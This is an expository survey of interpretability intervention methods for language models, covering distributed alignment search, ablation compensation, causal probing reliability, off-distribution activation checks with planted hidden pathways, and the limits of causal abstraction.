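The hypothesis is still correct, because the network has only rotated its inputs by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the activation back, one coordinate equals p and the other equals q. Copying the coordinate for p and then reapplying the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the output is true.

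Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. With R for the rotation and M for a mask that selects which rotated coordinates to copy, the swap is

h′ = R⁻¹[(1 − M)Rh_b + MRh_s]

where h_b and h_s are the base and source activations. For a single direction v of length 1, this simplifies to

h′ = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b) v

so the base activation keeps everything except its position along v. DAS starts with an arbitrary rotation, performs swaps on many pairs, and measures how far the network's outputs are from those the algorithm predicts. It then adjusts R by gradient descent to reduce the difference, while the network itself stays fixed. To test whether a state in Pythia-70m tracks the subject's number, a researcher would train v on sentence pairs with different nouns, so that copying the noun's identity doesn't help, and then measure IIA on new nouns and constructions.

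Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, with the objects equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The directions they found for the two intermediate comparisons reached an IIA of 100%, while alignments restricted to individual neurons reached at most 73%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the pairs used for training and the best of three runs.

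A second experiment shows that even a perfect IIA can leave a state's content unclear. A BERT model judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, as "in a car" follows from "in a taxi". DAS found a state that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But when the researchers searched within this state for the identity of the first word alone, they found it with an IIA of 97–98%. The state recorded the two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. The same check on the equality network scored about 50%, which is chance, so that state did hold the comparison itself. A direction that seems to hold grammatical number needs this check too, since it might identify the noun, with later layers looking up the number.

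DAS also requires the researcher to choose how many directions to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this choice with a learned mask and applies the method to Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions. However, a sufficiently flexible alignment map can make a false hypothesis fit.

### Necessary and sufficient states

Ablation tests whether a state is necessary for an output, and patching tests whether it is sufficient to produce one given the base input. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a network stores the subject's number in two places, A and B, using 1 for plural and 0 for singular. One version of the network writes a plural verb if either copy is 1, and another only if both are.

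| Test | Either copy is enough | Both copies are required |
|---|---|---|
| Plural subject, A changed to 0 | Still plural | Becomes singular |
| Singular subject, A changed to 1 | Becomes plural | Still singular |

Suppose a network stores two copies, A and B, of whether a subject is singular or plural. If either copy is enough, A is sufficient but not necessary, and a researcher who only removed A would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it. If the network needs both copies, A is necessary but not sufficient, and a researcher who only inserted a plural value into A would make the same mistake. Changing both copies reveals their role in both cases. Hao and Linzen had a similar problem with BERT when they edited only one position.

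### When later layers compensate

Even without a second copy, later layers can compensate for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network whose output is x + f. Normally x equals the input u and f is 0, so x supplies the entire output. If x has any other value, f becomes u. Ablating x by setting it to 0 therefore leaves the output at u.

The total effect of an ablation includes such reactions. The direct effect is measured with every later part held at its value from the ordinary run, so those parts cannot react. In this example, the total effect is 0 and the direct effect is −u.

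McGrath and colleagues measured how much each layer of a language model contributed to the score of the model's preferred word, and how much that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. The model had 7 billion parameters, and they tested it on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Later layers compensated most when the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, restoring about 70% of the lost score. If an attention layer there had contributed 2 points, removing it would lower the score by only about 0.6.

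Some later attention layers compensated by increasing their contribution. Some of the MLPs (the parts of a layer that work on each position separately) normally reduce the score of the leading word, and they reduced it less after the ablation. This raised the score without replacing the missing information, so not all of the compensation came from backup mechanisms. Dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, can't have caused the compensation, because the model was never trained with it.

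*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that Pythia-1B partly compensates for the removal of many individual attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer). This happened even for heads in the last layer, where the only remaining step that can compensate is the final rescaling of the activation.

A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a state is unimportant. But the direct effect can't replace the total effect, because it misses any influence that passes through later layers. For example, the activation at "keys" has no direct effect on the verb after "cabinet", since attention must first carry its information to the later position. A researcher who suspects compensation should measure how later parts change after the ablation, then ablate the state together with the parts that compensate for it.

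### Repairing a wrong internal value

Harding uses interventions to test her criteria of use and misrepresentation. Nobody knows exactly how the downstream part of a network reads an activation, so in its place she uses probes that predict the property successfully and read it in a way the downstream part plausibly could.

Her *ablate* intervention must make all of these probes less certain about the property. If g(h) is a probe's probability distribution over labels and H its entropy, the edited activation h′ must satisfy

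H(g(h′)) > H(g(h))

The edit must also leave the outputs of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If it satisfies both conditions and the model's output gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information. For "the man with the children", the probabilities might be expected to change from 99% for "is" and 1% for "are" to 50% each. If the output gets worse in some unrelated way, Harding takes this as evidence that the edit disturbed another property.

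A *modify* intervention moves the probes towards a chosen label distribution q, again without disturbing other properties:

KL(q ‖ g(h′)) < KL(q ‖ g(h))

A *correct* intervention is a modify intervention in which q is the true label. It directly tests for misrepresentation. The researcher takes an input on which the model fails, corrects the internal value, and checks whether the output improves. In Harding's toy example, if BERT wrongly represents "waltzes" as a verb, changing the state to "noun" should make it rate the sentence more favourably.

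For grammatical number, the test needs sentences where the model prefers the wrong verb form, such as "is" after "The keys near the cabinet". If probes decode the subject as singular, and changing the internal state to its usual plural value makes the model prefer "are", the wrong internal value explains the error. If the change has no effect, the error probably arose elsewhere.

A weakness of the test is that Harding's condition requires only that the probes move closer to the truth. An edit that raises a probe's probability for "plural" from 70% to 90% meets it, even though the probe already indicated the right answer. A gain in accuracy could then come from strengthening a correct signal, as may have happened in the LSTM experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues. To isolate cases where the value is reversed, the researcher should select errors in which the probes indicate the wrong grammatical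 number before the edit. She should also avoid making the corrected value stronger than it usually is, because an exaggerated plural signal might override a mistake elsewhere. As a control, she can apply random edits of the same size.

### Completeness and selectivity

Harding's conditions are ideals, and real interventions meet them only partly. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure how closely. Completeness is how fully an edit changes the intended property, and selectivity is how little it changes others. (This is not the selectivity of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.)

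They measure both with validation probes, trained on different data from the probes that guide the edits. For an edit that should change the subject from singular to plural,

completeness = 1 − TV(P_after, P_target)

where P_after is the validation probe's distribution after the edit, P_target gives "plural" a probability of 1, and TV is the total variation distance, which for two labels is simply the difference in the probability of either one. For another property, such as the number of the nearest noun,

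selectivity = 1 − TV(P_after, P_before) / m

where m is the largest change possible from the starting distribution. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Suppose a validation probe gives "plural subject" a probability of 0.9 after the edit, so completeness is 0.9. For the nearest noun, the probability of "singular" falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which is half the largest possible change of 0.8, so selectivity is 0.5. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.4, or 0.64, compared with an ordinary average of 0.70. The harmonic mean is low when either measure is low, even if the other is high. For example, an edit that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but little or no completeness.

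Canby and colleagues tested six methods on subject-verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences. INLP and RLACE remove directions that linear classifiers use to predict grammatical number. AlterRep moves the activation across such classifiers' decision boundaries. The other three methods train a nonlinear probe and use its gradients to find a small change to the activation that flips the probe's prediction. The table gives the best reliability in the final layer for the three methods they tested on every model.

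| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (linear removal) | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| AlterRep (linear reversal) | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| FGSM (nonlinear reversal) | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |

The nonlinear methods were the most reliable on every model except BERT, where AlterRep did better in the last three layers. These tests used nonlinear validation probes, which could have favoured nonlinear edits, but linear ones gave very similar results. Every method lost some selectivity as it gained completeness. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70m and found that a newer method, HDMI, was more reliable than AlterRep and two of the gradient methods in most tests.

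More complete edits generally had a larger effect on the model's choice of verb, so an incomplete edit can make a state look unused. But the gradient methods damaged accuracy most at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they also disturbed the number of the nearest noun. A researcher who chose the strength with the largest effect would wrongly attribute some of this unintended damage to the subject's number. She should use validation probes to set the strength before looking at the output.

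### A five-stage study of GPT-2 small

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) combines several of these methods in five stages: stating hypotheses, extracting features, testing them causally, changing the inputs, and evaluating the features as monitors. The study used GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, so it demonstrates the procedure rather than providing evidence about current systems.

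The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the museum, Tom gave a book to". The correct answer is the name that appears only once, here "Mary". GPT-2 small preferred it in every test prompt, by an average of 3.73 points over the other name. Patching a single attention head in layer 9 recovered 1.02 times the difference between paired runs. Recovery can exceed 1 because other parts of the model lower the preference for the correct name. For example, patching one head in layer 10 gave a recovery of −0.54.

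Munigety then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations at the end of the prompt, before layer 9. For each of 16 names, the autoencoder produced at least one feature that was strongly active when that person was the recipient and nearly inactive when that person was the giver. Removing one such feature reduced the model's lead for the correct name by an average of 0.67 points when the feature's name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise.

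Removing fifteen name-selective features together lowered the average lead from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered 98.4% of prompts correctly. The model therefore doesn't need these features to answer correctly, but its high accuracy doesn't rule out that it uses them. A lead of more than 3 points can shrink considerably before the answer changes, so the change in the lead is a more sensitive measure than accuracy.

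The most selective features tended to have the smallest effects. Munigety measured selectivity as a feature's activity when its name was the recipient divided by its activity when the same name was the giver. The feature for "Sid" had a ratio of about 321 and an effect of 0.34 points, while the one for "Jane" had a ratio of 19 and an effect of 1.16. Across ten features the correlation was r = −0.56, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.88 to 0.11. That sample is too small to establish that selectivity and causal effect are inversely related in general, but choosing features by selectivity would have put two of those with the weakest effects first. Part of the problem may be that the ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero.

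Munigety rewrote the prompts in the form "After Mary and Tom arrived at the museum, it was Tom who handed a book to". The features remained about as active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 points. The effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08 for "Sid", but only from 0.92 to 0.74 for "Mary". The layer 9 attention head still recovered 0.96 of the difference between runs, so the model apparently solved the reworded task in much the same way while relying less on these particular features.

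The features still scored an AUROC of 1.00 as detectors with the new wording. But the negative examples didn't contain the feature's name, so a feature that registered only the name would also have scored 1.00. To show that the model still uses a feature, researchers need to repeat the intervention, not just the detection test, on each kind of input that the claim covers.

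## Checking that an intervention keeps the model in its normal range

Patching, steering and DAS all insert an activation that the model's earlier layers did not compute for the current input. If this activation lies outside the natural range, the model may reach the predicted answer through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, and the experiment will misrepresent how the model normally works.

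### Why swapping coordinates leaves the natural range

Grant and colleagues give a geometric argument that copying part of one natural activation into another is bound to produce an unnatural one if a researcher tries enough swaps. Suppose activations have two dimensions, and those produced by ordinary inputs fill a disk of radius 1 centred on zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues proved that this can happen in every convex region (one without dents or holes) except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

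In a box-shaped set of activations, every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others, but real features are rarely that independent. If one direction encodes grammatical number and others encode the noun, copying "singular" into the activation for "scissors" creates a combination that English text hardly ever contains. The same argument applies to DAS, because it swaps coordinates after a rotation.

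Grant and colleagues also measured how far difference-of-means edits, sparse autoencoders and DAS move activations from their natural distribution in practice, using Llama-based models. With all three methods, the edited activations differed more from natural ones than natural samples differed from each other.

### When a departure matters

Many edits that move an activation outside its normal range are harmless. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v in the null space of W (meaning Wv = 0), then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream changes.

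Grant and colleagues also constructed a small network in which a departure is harmful. It receives four numbers (a, b, c, d) and has three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network outputs "class A" if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is above zero. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last two rows of the table show the result of adding this difference to the class B activations.

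| Activation | (a, b, c, d) | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

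The edit appears to turn both class B activations into class A, but in case 1 the whole sum comes from u₃, which is zero on every natural activation. If the researcher moves each edited activation to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the nearest point between the two natural class A activations, the sum falls to 0 and the edit no longer appears to work.

An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of this network, the edited activation still produced "class A" in some contexts, but in others it made the network output a third class, which a natural activation would not have done.

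An intervention needs to keep the model in its normal range if the researcher claims that the model itself uses a direction, but not if the claim is only that the direction can control the output.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described one way in which DAS can mislead. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output:

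h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Normally, only h₃ affects the output. The unit h₁ varies with x but is disconnected from the output, while h₂ is connected but is 0 for every input. Suppose a researcher patches along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, with x = 1 in the base run and x = 5 in the source run. The difference in h₁ between the two runs then makes h₂ nonzero, and the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched h₃.

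Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task that Munigety also used, where the model must end a sentence about two people with the name that has appeared only once. This requires information about which of the two names came first. They used DAS to look for this information in two places after the attention step of one layer: inside the layer's MLP, where the output weights ignore at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, and in the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Above 100%, the model favors the wrong name on average.

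| What they patched | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, a part of the direction is "disconnected" if the three attention heads that mainly determine the name don't read it. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole activation had no such effect. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is weak evidence of what the layer has learned.

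In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary in directions that the next step ignores, so a genuine direction will usually have a disconnected part too. When they remove this part from h₃ in the copying network, only 20% of the effect remains, and the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5.

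This calculation is weaker than it looks because it leaves the remaining vector at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 restores the full output of 5. The same is true of the suspect direction between h₁ and h₂, because a single output depends on only one direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works in a larger model.

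Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a model's preference can halve without changing its answer, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's usual preference on this task was about 3.5 points, so a 46.7% shift is substantial. Makelov and colleagues argue that three such components together would change the answer.

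The reply is more convincing about a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained to replace "Paris" with "Rome" in one sentence may have no wider meaning. The name experiment doesn't have this weakness because its test used new names and sentence templates.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel out, and that a patch separates them. They consider this unlikely because they argue that nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a model should contain such a direction. Both groups found a strong signal for name position in the residual stream and almost none in the MLP. They disagree about how to describe the MLP result and how often such directions would mislead a careful researcher. Answering the second question requires cases where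 the true mechanism is known.

### Planting hidden pathways in real models

Liu and Chen created such cases for *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. They then ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, most with pathways and some without. The two tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

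Each pathway consists of 24 extra units. A unit activates only when its input exceeds the highest value reached on any test prompt, plus a margin. The units therefore stay inactive on unedited prompts and don't change the model's decisions, but an intervention can activate them. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off and repeat the intervention. If an intervention produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success.

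They made four kinds of pathway. In the first three, the units write directly to the output, drive one existing neuron, or drive 64 existing neurons. In the fourth, the units drive 128 neurons but keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

### Why distance is a poor guide

The obvious check is to measure how far an edited activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tested whether this distance could identify successful interventions that worked through the wrong mechanism. They measured the distance to the nearest natural activation and to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations. On the gender task, these measures gave AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task.

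Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can trigger a hidden pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger edit. Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance along each direction relative to the natural spread in that direction, did better in some tests but scored as low as 0.28 in others.

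*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score other models' answers during training. The library applies this kind of check by flagging patched activations with a large Mahalanobis distance, and it labels them "pernicious" if they also have a large effect. But a genuine success can meet both conditions, and an edit can trigger a hidden pathway without being flagged by the distance threshold or any other test at the edited site.

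### Clamping later units to their natural values

Liu and Chen therefore look at what happens after the edit. Their test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), has four steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and group the runs by answer. For each answer, record the range of every MLP neuron in the layers after the edit, at the last word of the prompt. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
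2. Run the intervention and record the answer and its margin, which is the difference between the scores of the two possible answers.
3. Repeat the intervention, but clamp the later neurons to the ranges recorded for that answer. A neuron above its range is lowered to the top of the range, and one below is raised to the bottom. This proceeds layer by layer, so each layer responds to the clamped values before it.
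4. Divide the margin lost by the median margin in ordinary runs.

With m for the margin in favour of the answer that the intervention produced,

HPC = max(0, m − m_clamped) / median ordinary margin

Suppose the median margin is 3 points, and an edit to "The key near the cabinet" puts "are" 2.5 points ahead of "is". If "are" is still 2.2 points ahead after clamping, the loss is 0.3 points and HPC is 0.1, so the decision hardly depends on unusual activity. If clamping puts "is" ahead by 1 point, the loss is 3.5 points and HPC is about 1.2. A departure from the normal range in the null space changes nothing downstream, so it doesn't raise HPC.

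The table shows AUROCs for identifying wrong-mechanism successes in Qwen2.5-7B. "Distance" is the distance to the fitted surface at the edited site. In the "projected" version, the researchers first move each later layer's activity onto a surface fitted through its 30 nearest natural neighbours, then clamp it.

| What the hidden pathway drives | Number: distance | Number: clamped | Number: projected | Gender: distance | Gender: clamped | Gender: projected |
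|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output directly | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| One existing neuron | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 128 neurons, all kept in range | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Across all four models, clamping scored 0.82 to 1.00 on the pathways that push individual units out of range. These scores result partly from the design, because Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success by switching the pathway off. Clamping a planted unit to its natural range does nearly the same thing when that unit is always zero in ordinary runs.

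Pathways that stay in range are the harder cases, and clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on them in the three larger models. Projection raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's number task, but it did not help enough on Qwen's gender task, where no method was reliable. The test covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it can miss a pathway that runs through attention. Later layers can also compensate for clamping, as they do for ablation, so the lost margin is only an estimate.

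### What happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how often models have such pathways naturally. Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful interventions of any standard type had an HPC above 1 in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and none did in Qwen. The standard types were whole-activation patches, difference-of-means edits and DAS, including DAS directions mixed with random ones.

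They then reran DAS without allowing it to use the direction it had originally found or the directions in which natural activations vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one of these high-variance directions excluded, the restricted search succeeded 2,232 times, and none of the successes had an HPC above 1. This supports Wu and colleagues' point that a genuine signal can extend well beyond a few directions. Success in an unexpected place is therefore not by itself evidence of a hidden pathway.

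In Qwen, by contrast, about 30% of the restricted successes on the number task exceeded the threshold, both with one main direction excluded (49 of 154) and with four (47 of 155). All of these cases came from edits at the last word of the prompt that drove neurons active in ordinary runs outside their normal range. Liu and Chen call the cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

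The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against pathways that move individual units out of their normal range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual units left their range, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed inside it. A natural pathway that kept every unit in range would almost certainly have gone unnoticed.

### Penalties during the search

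DAS is especially vulnerable because it searches for whatever direction produces the right answers. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with the first three kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of DAS's successes on the gender task depended mainly on the pathways. On the number task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, where the model's own signal was strong, but 47–76% in Qwen. High interchange accuracy therefore doesn't prove that DAS has found the natural mechanism.

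One remedy is to penalise the search for producing unusual activity in later layers. On GPT-2's gender task, such a penalty cut the share of successes that depended on these pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when the search was restricted to exclude the genuine directions, 92–100% of the remaining successes on that task still relied on the planted pathways, even with the penalty. Liu and Chen have tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

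Grant and colleagues apply a penalty at the edited site instead. They average natural activations that have the feature values the edit is supposed to produce, and penalise DAS when the edited activations are far from this average. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task, it also helped the learned directions work on new classes. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures from natural activations, and Liu and Chen's results show that an edit can be close to natural activations and still work through the wrong pathway.

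### Using natural activations, or the surface they occupy

A simpler way to stay in range is to insert only activations recorded on other inputs. Resample ablation does this, and causal scrubbing (2022) uses such replacements to test a whole hypothesis. The model did produce each inserted activation, but it may not normally occur alongside the other activations in the run. For instance, if a researcher replaces the activation for "key" with one for "keys" at one position, other positions may still hold information about "key".

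Steering needs intermediate values, so recorded activations are not enough. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and found that the seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week. They then fitted a smooth curve through them. Ordinary steering from h₀ to h₁ follows a straight line:

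h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁

Manifold steering moves along the curve instead. If s(u) is the point at position u on the curve, and u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two ends, then

h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁)

Here t runs from 0 to 1. Along the curve, the model's answer moved through neighbouring days in order. Along the straight line, which cuts across the loop, probability jumped between non-adjacent days. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those of ordinary runs. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the deviation was lower along the curve by a factor of 2.8 on average.

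They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order. The paths they found followed the fitted curve better than a straight line (R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays), although the match was looser for ages (0.47 against 0.24). This is good evidence that the curve matters to the model's behaviour.

The method requires enough labelled values to fit a curve. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) removes the need for labels by learning the surface from the activations. Steering along a curve is less useful for a feature with two values, such as grammatical number, because there are no intermediate answers to pass through.

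### A practical order of checks

Suppose a researcher has used DAS to find a direction at the word "keys" that seems to control whether Pythia-6.9B writes "is" or "are". A test on new sentences may be enough to show that the direction can control the verb, but to claim that the model normally uses it, she needs to check the intervention itself, starting with the tests that take the least effort.

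A researcher can begin by comparing the size of the edit with the natural variation at the same layer and position. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, in Gemma 3, edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times their length. For natural pairs, the middle 90% of values ran from 0.997 to 1.000 for similarity and from 0.90 to 1.11 for length. The lengths match well, but a similarity of 0.991 would be above 0.99 and still unusually low. The study also includes a more informative control. Patching at one position recovered 24.3% of the difference in the model's stated confidence, while patching at the next position, where the activations were just as similar, recovered none, so general disruption from the edit is unlikely to explain the effect. A very large departure from natural variation is a reason to reduce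 the edit, but a small one doesn't show that the proposed mechanism is right.

Next, she should patch the whole activation at "keys" from a matching sentence. If patching the single direction has a strong effect but patching the whole activation does not, the direction may be combining a disconnected part with a dormant one. For a direction inside an MLP, she should also remove the part that the output weights ignore. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream where possible, because information passing from earlier to later layers at a given position has to go through it.

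If the direction passes, she can run the clamping test on the successful edits, in both the plain and the projected versions. She should also plant a few pathways to see which kinds the test can detect in her model. If many of the successful edits fail the test, she can retrain DAS with a penalty on later layers and test again. Passing would still not rule out a pathway that uses unusual combinations of ordinary values, or a false feature built from directions that are active in ordinary runs. She should then repeat the intervention in other contexts, such as longer sentences and different verbs, because an edit that looks harmless in one template may have side effects in another.

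One more check is necessary if she wants to use the measured effect in a larger explanation of the model. Suppose that component A feeds into component B, and that patching B changes the verb score by 0.5. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that patching one component at a time generally can't show whether B would still contribute 0.5 if A changed. They propose measuring the output y in four runs, with A and B each either at its ordinary value or at a replacement value (A′ and B′):

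change in B's effect = [y(A′, B′) − y(A′, B)] − [y(A, B′) − y(A, B)]

For two connected attention heads in GPT-2 small's name task, the median change was 2.62% of the effect's typical size, and a repeat on 24 new prompts gave similarly small changes. Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The run with A′ and B also holds B at a value it might never take after A has changed, so these runs need the range checks too.

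## Intervention tests that a false hypothesis can pass

An intervention can keep every activation in its natural range and still support a false claim. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a change of coordinates in which swapping activations has the effects a hypothesis predicts. If the search has enough freedom, it finds one even when the hypothesis is false.

### When a network implements an algorithm

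The theory behind interchange interventions is known as causal abstraction. It treats the network and the hypothesised algorithm as two causal models, sets of variables in which some values determine others. The network implements the algorithm if every change to the algorithm's variables has the same effect as the matching change in the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

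τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network, and ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. Applying i to the network, running it and translating the result with τ must give the same values as applying ω(i) to the algorithm and running it.

The algorithm's variables rarely correspond to single neurons, so the translation usually includes an alignment map, which rewrites activations in new coordinates. Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and one of their examples shows how much the choice of class matters. The example uses the task with two pairs of objects from the first DAS experiments. The algorithm checks whether each pair match, and then whether the two answers agree. The circuit has one unit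 for whether the first pair match and another that computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No unit records whether the second pair match, but this can be worked out, because the second pair match exactly when the two units agree.

Under a map that allows this recombination, the circuit implements the algorithm. But the corresponding interventions are strange. To set "the first pair match" to false, a researcher has to fix the first unit's value and replace the rule the second unit follows. The definition includes no criterion for whether such a map should be allowed.

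Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem long before neural networks became common. They argued that the notion of implementing a computation becomes trivial if it only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones. A common reply was that the mapping must also preserve cause and effect, but a theorem from 2025 shows that this requirement alone does not solve the problem.

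### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map may be any invertible function, any network that performs a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. A function is invertible if it gives every activation its own translation, from which one can recover the original. The theorem makes five assumptions:

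1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one by one, as with texts or digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
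5. The network performs the task correctly.

Most of these are mild for language models. The second, for instance, holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models.

The proof relies on the space of possible activations being uncountable, while ordinary inputs use only countably many of them, which leaves uncountably many unused. The map first gives each ordinary activation new coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate identifies the input. Suppose "The key near the cabinet" is input 17 and "The keys near the cabinet" is input 42. With three coordinates, their activations could become (17, 17, 17) and (42, 42, 42). Replacing the first coordinate of (17, 17, 17) with that of (42, 42, 42) gives (42, 17, 17).

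No sentence produces that combination, so the map can translate it back into any unused activation. Matching the algorithm requires an unused activation that makes the network write "are", and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. Repeating this for every combination produces a perfect match. The map is then a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network does little more than produce each output.

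### Matching an algorithm to an untrained model

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it by training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of map: swaps of individual neurons, linear maps as used in DAS, and reversible neural networks, which are nonlinear. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps matched the algorithm much worse in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers, but this difference disappeared with the nonlinear maps. The most complex nonlinear map reached an interchange intervention accuracy above 80% even on untrained networks.

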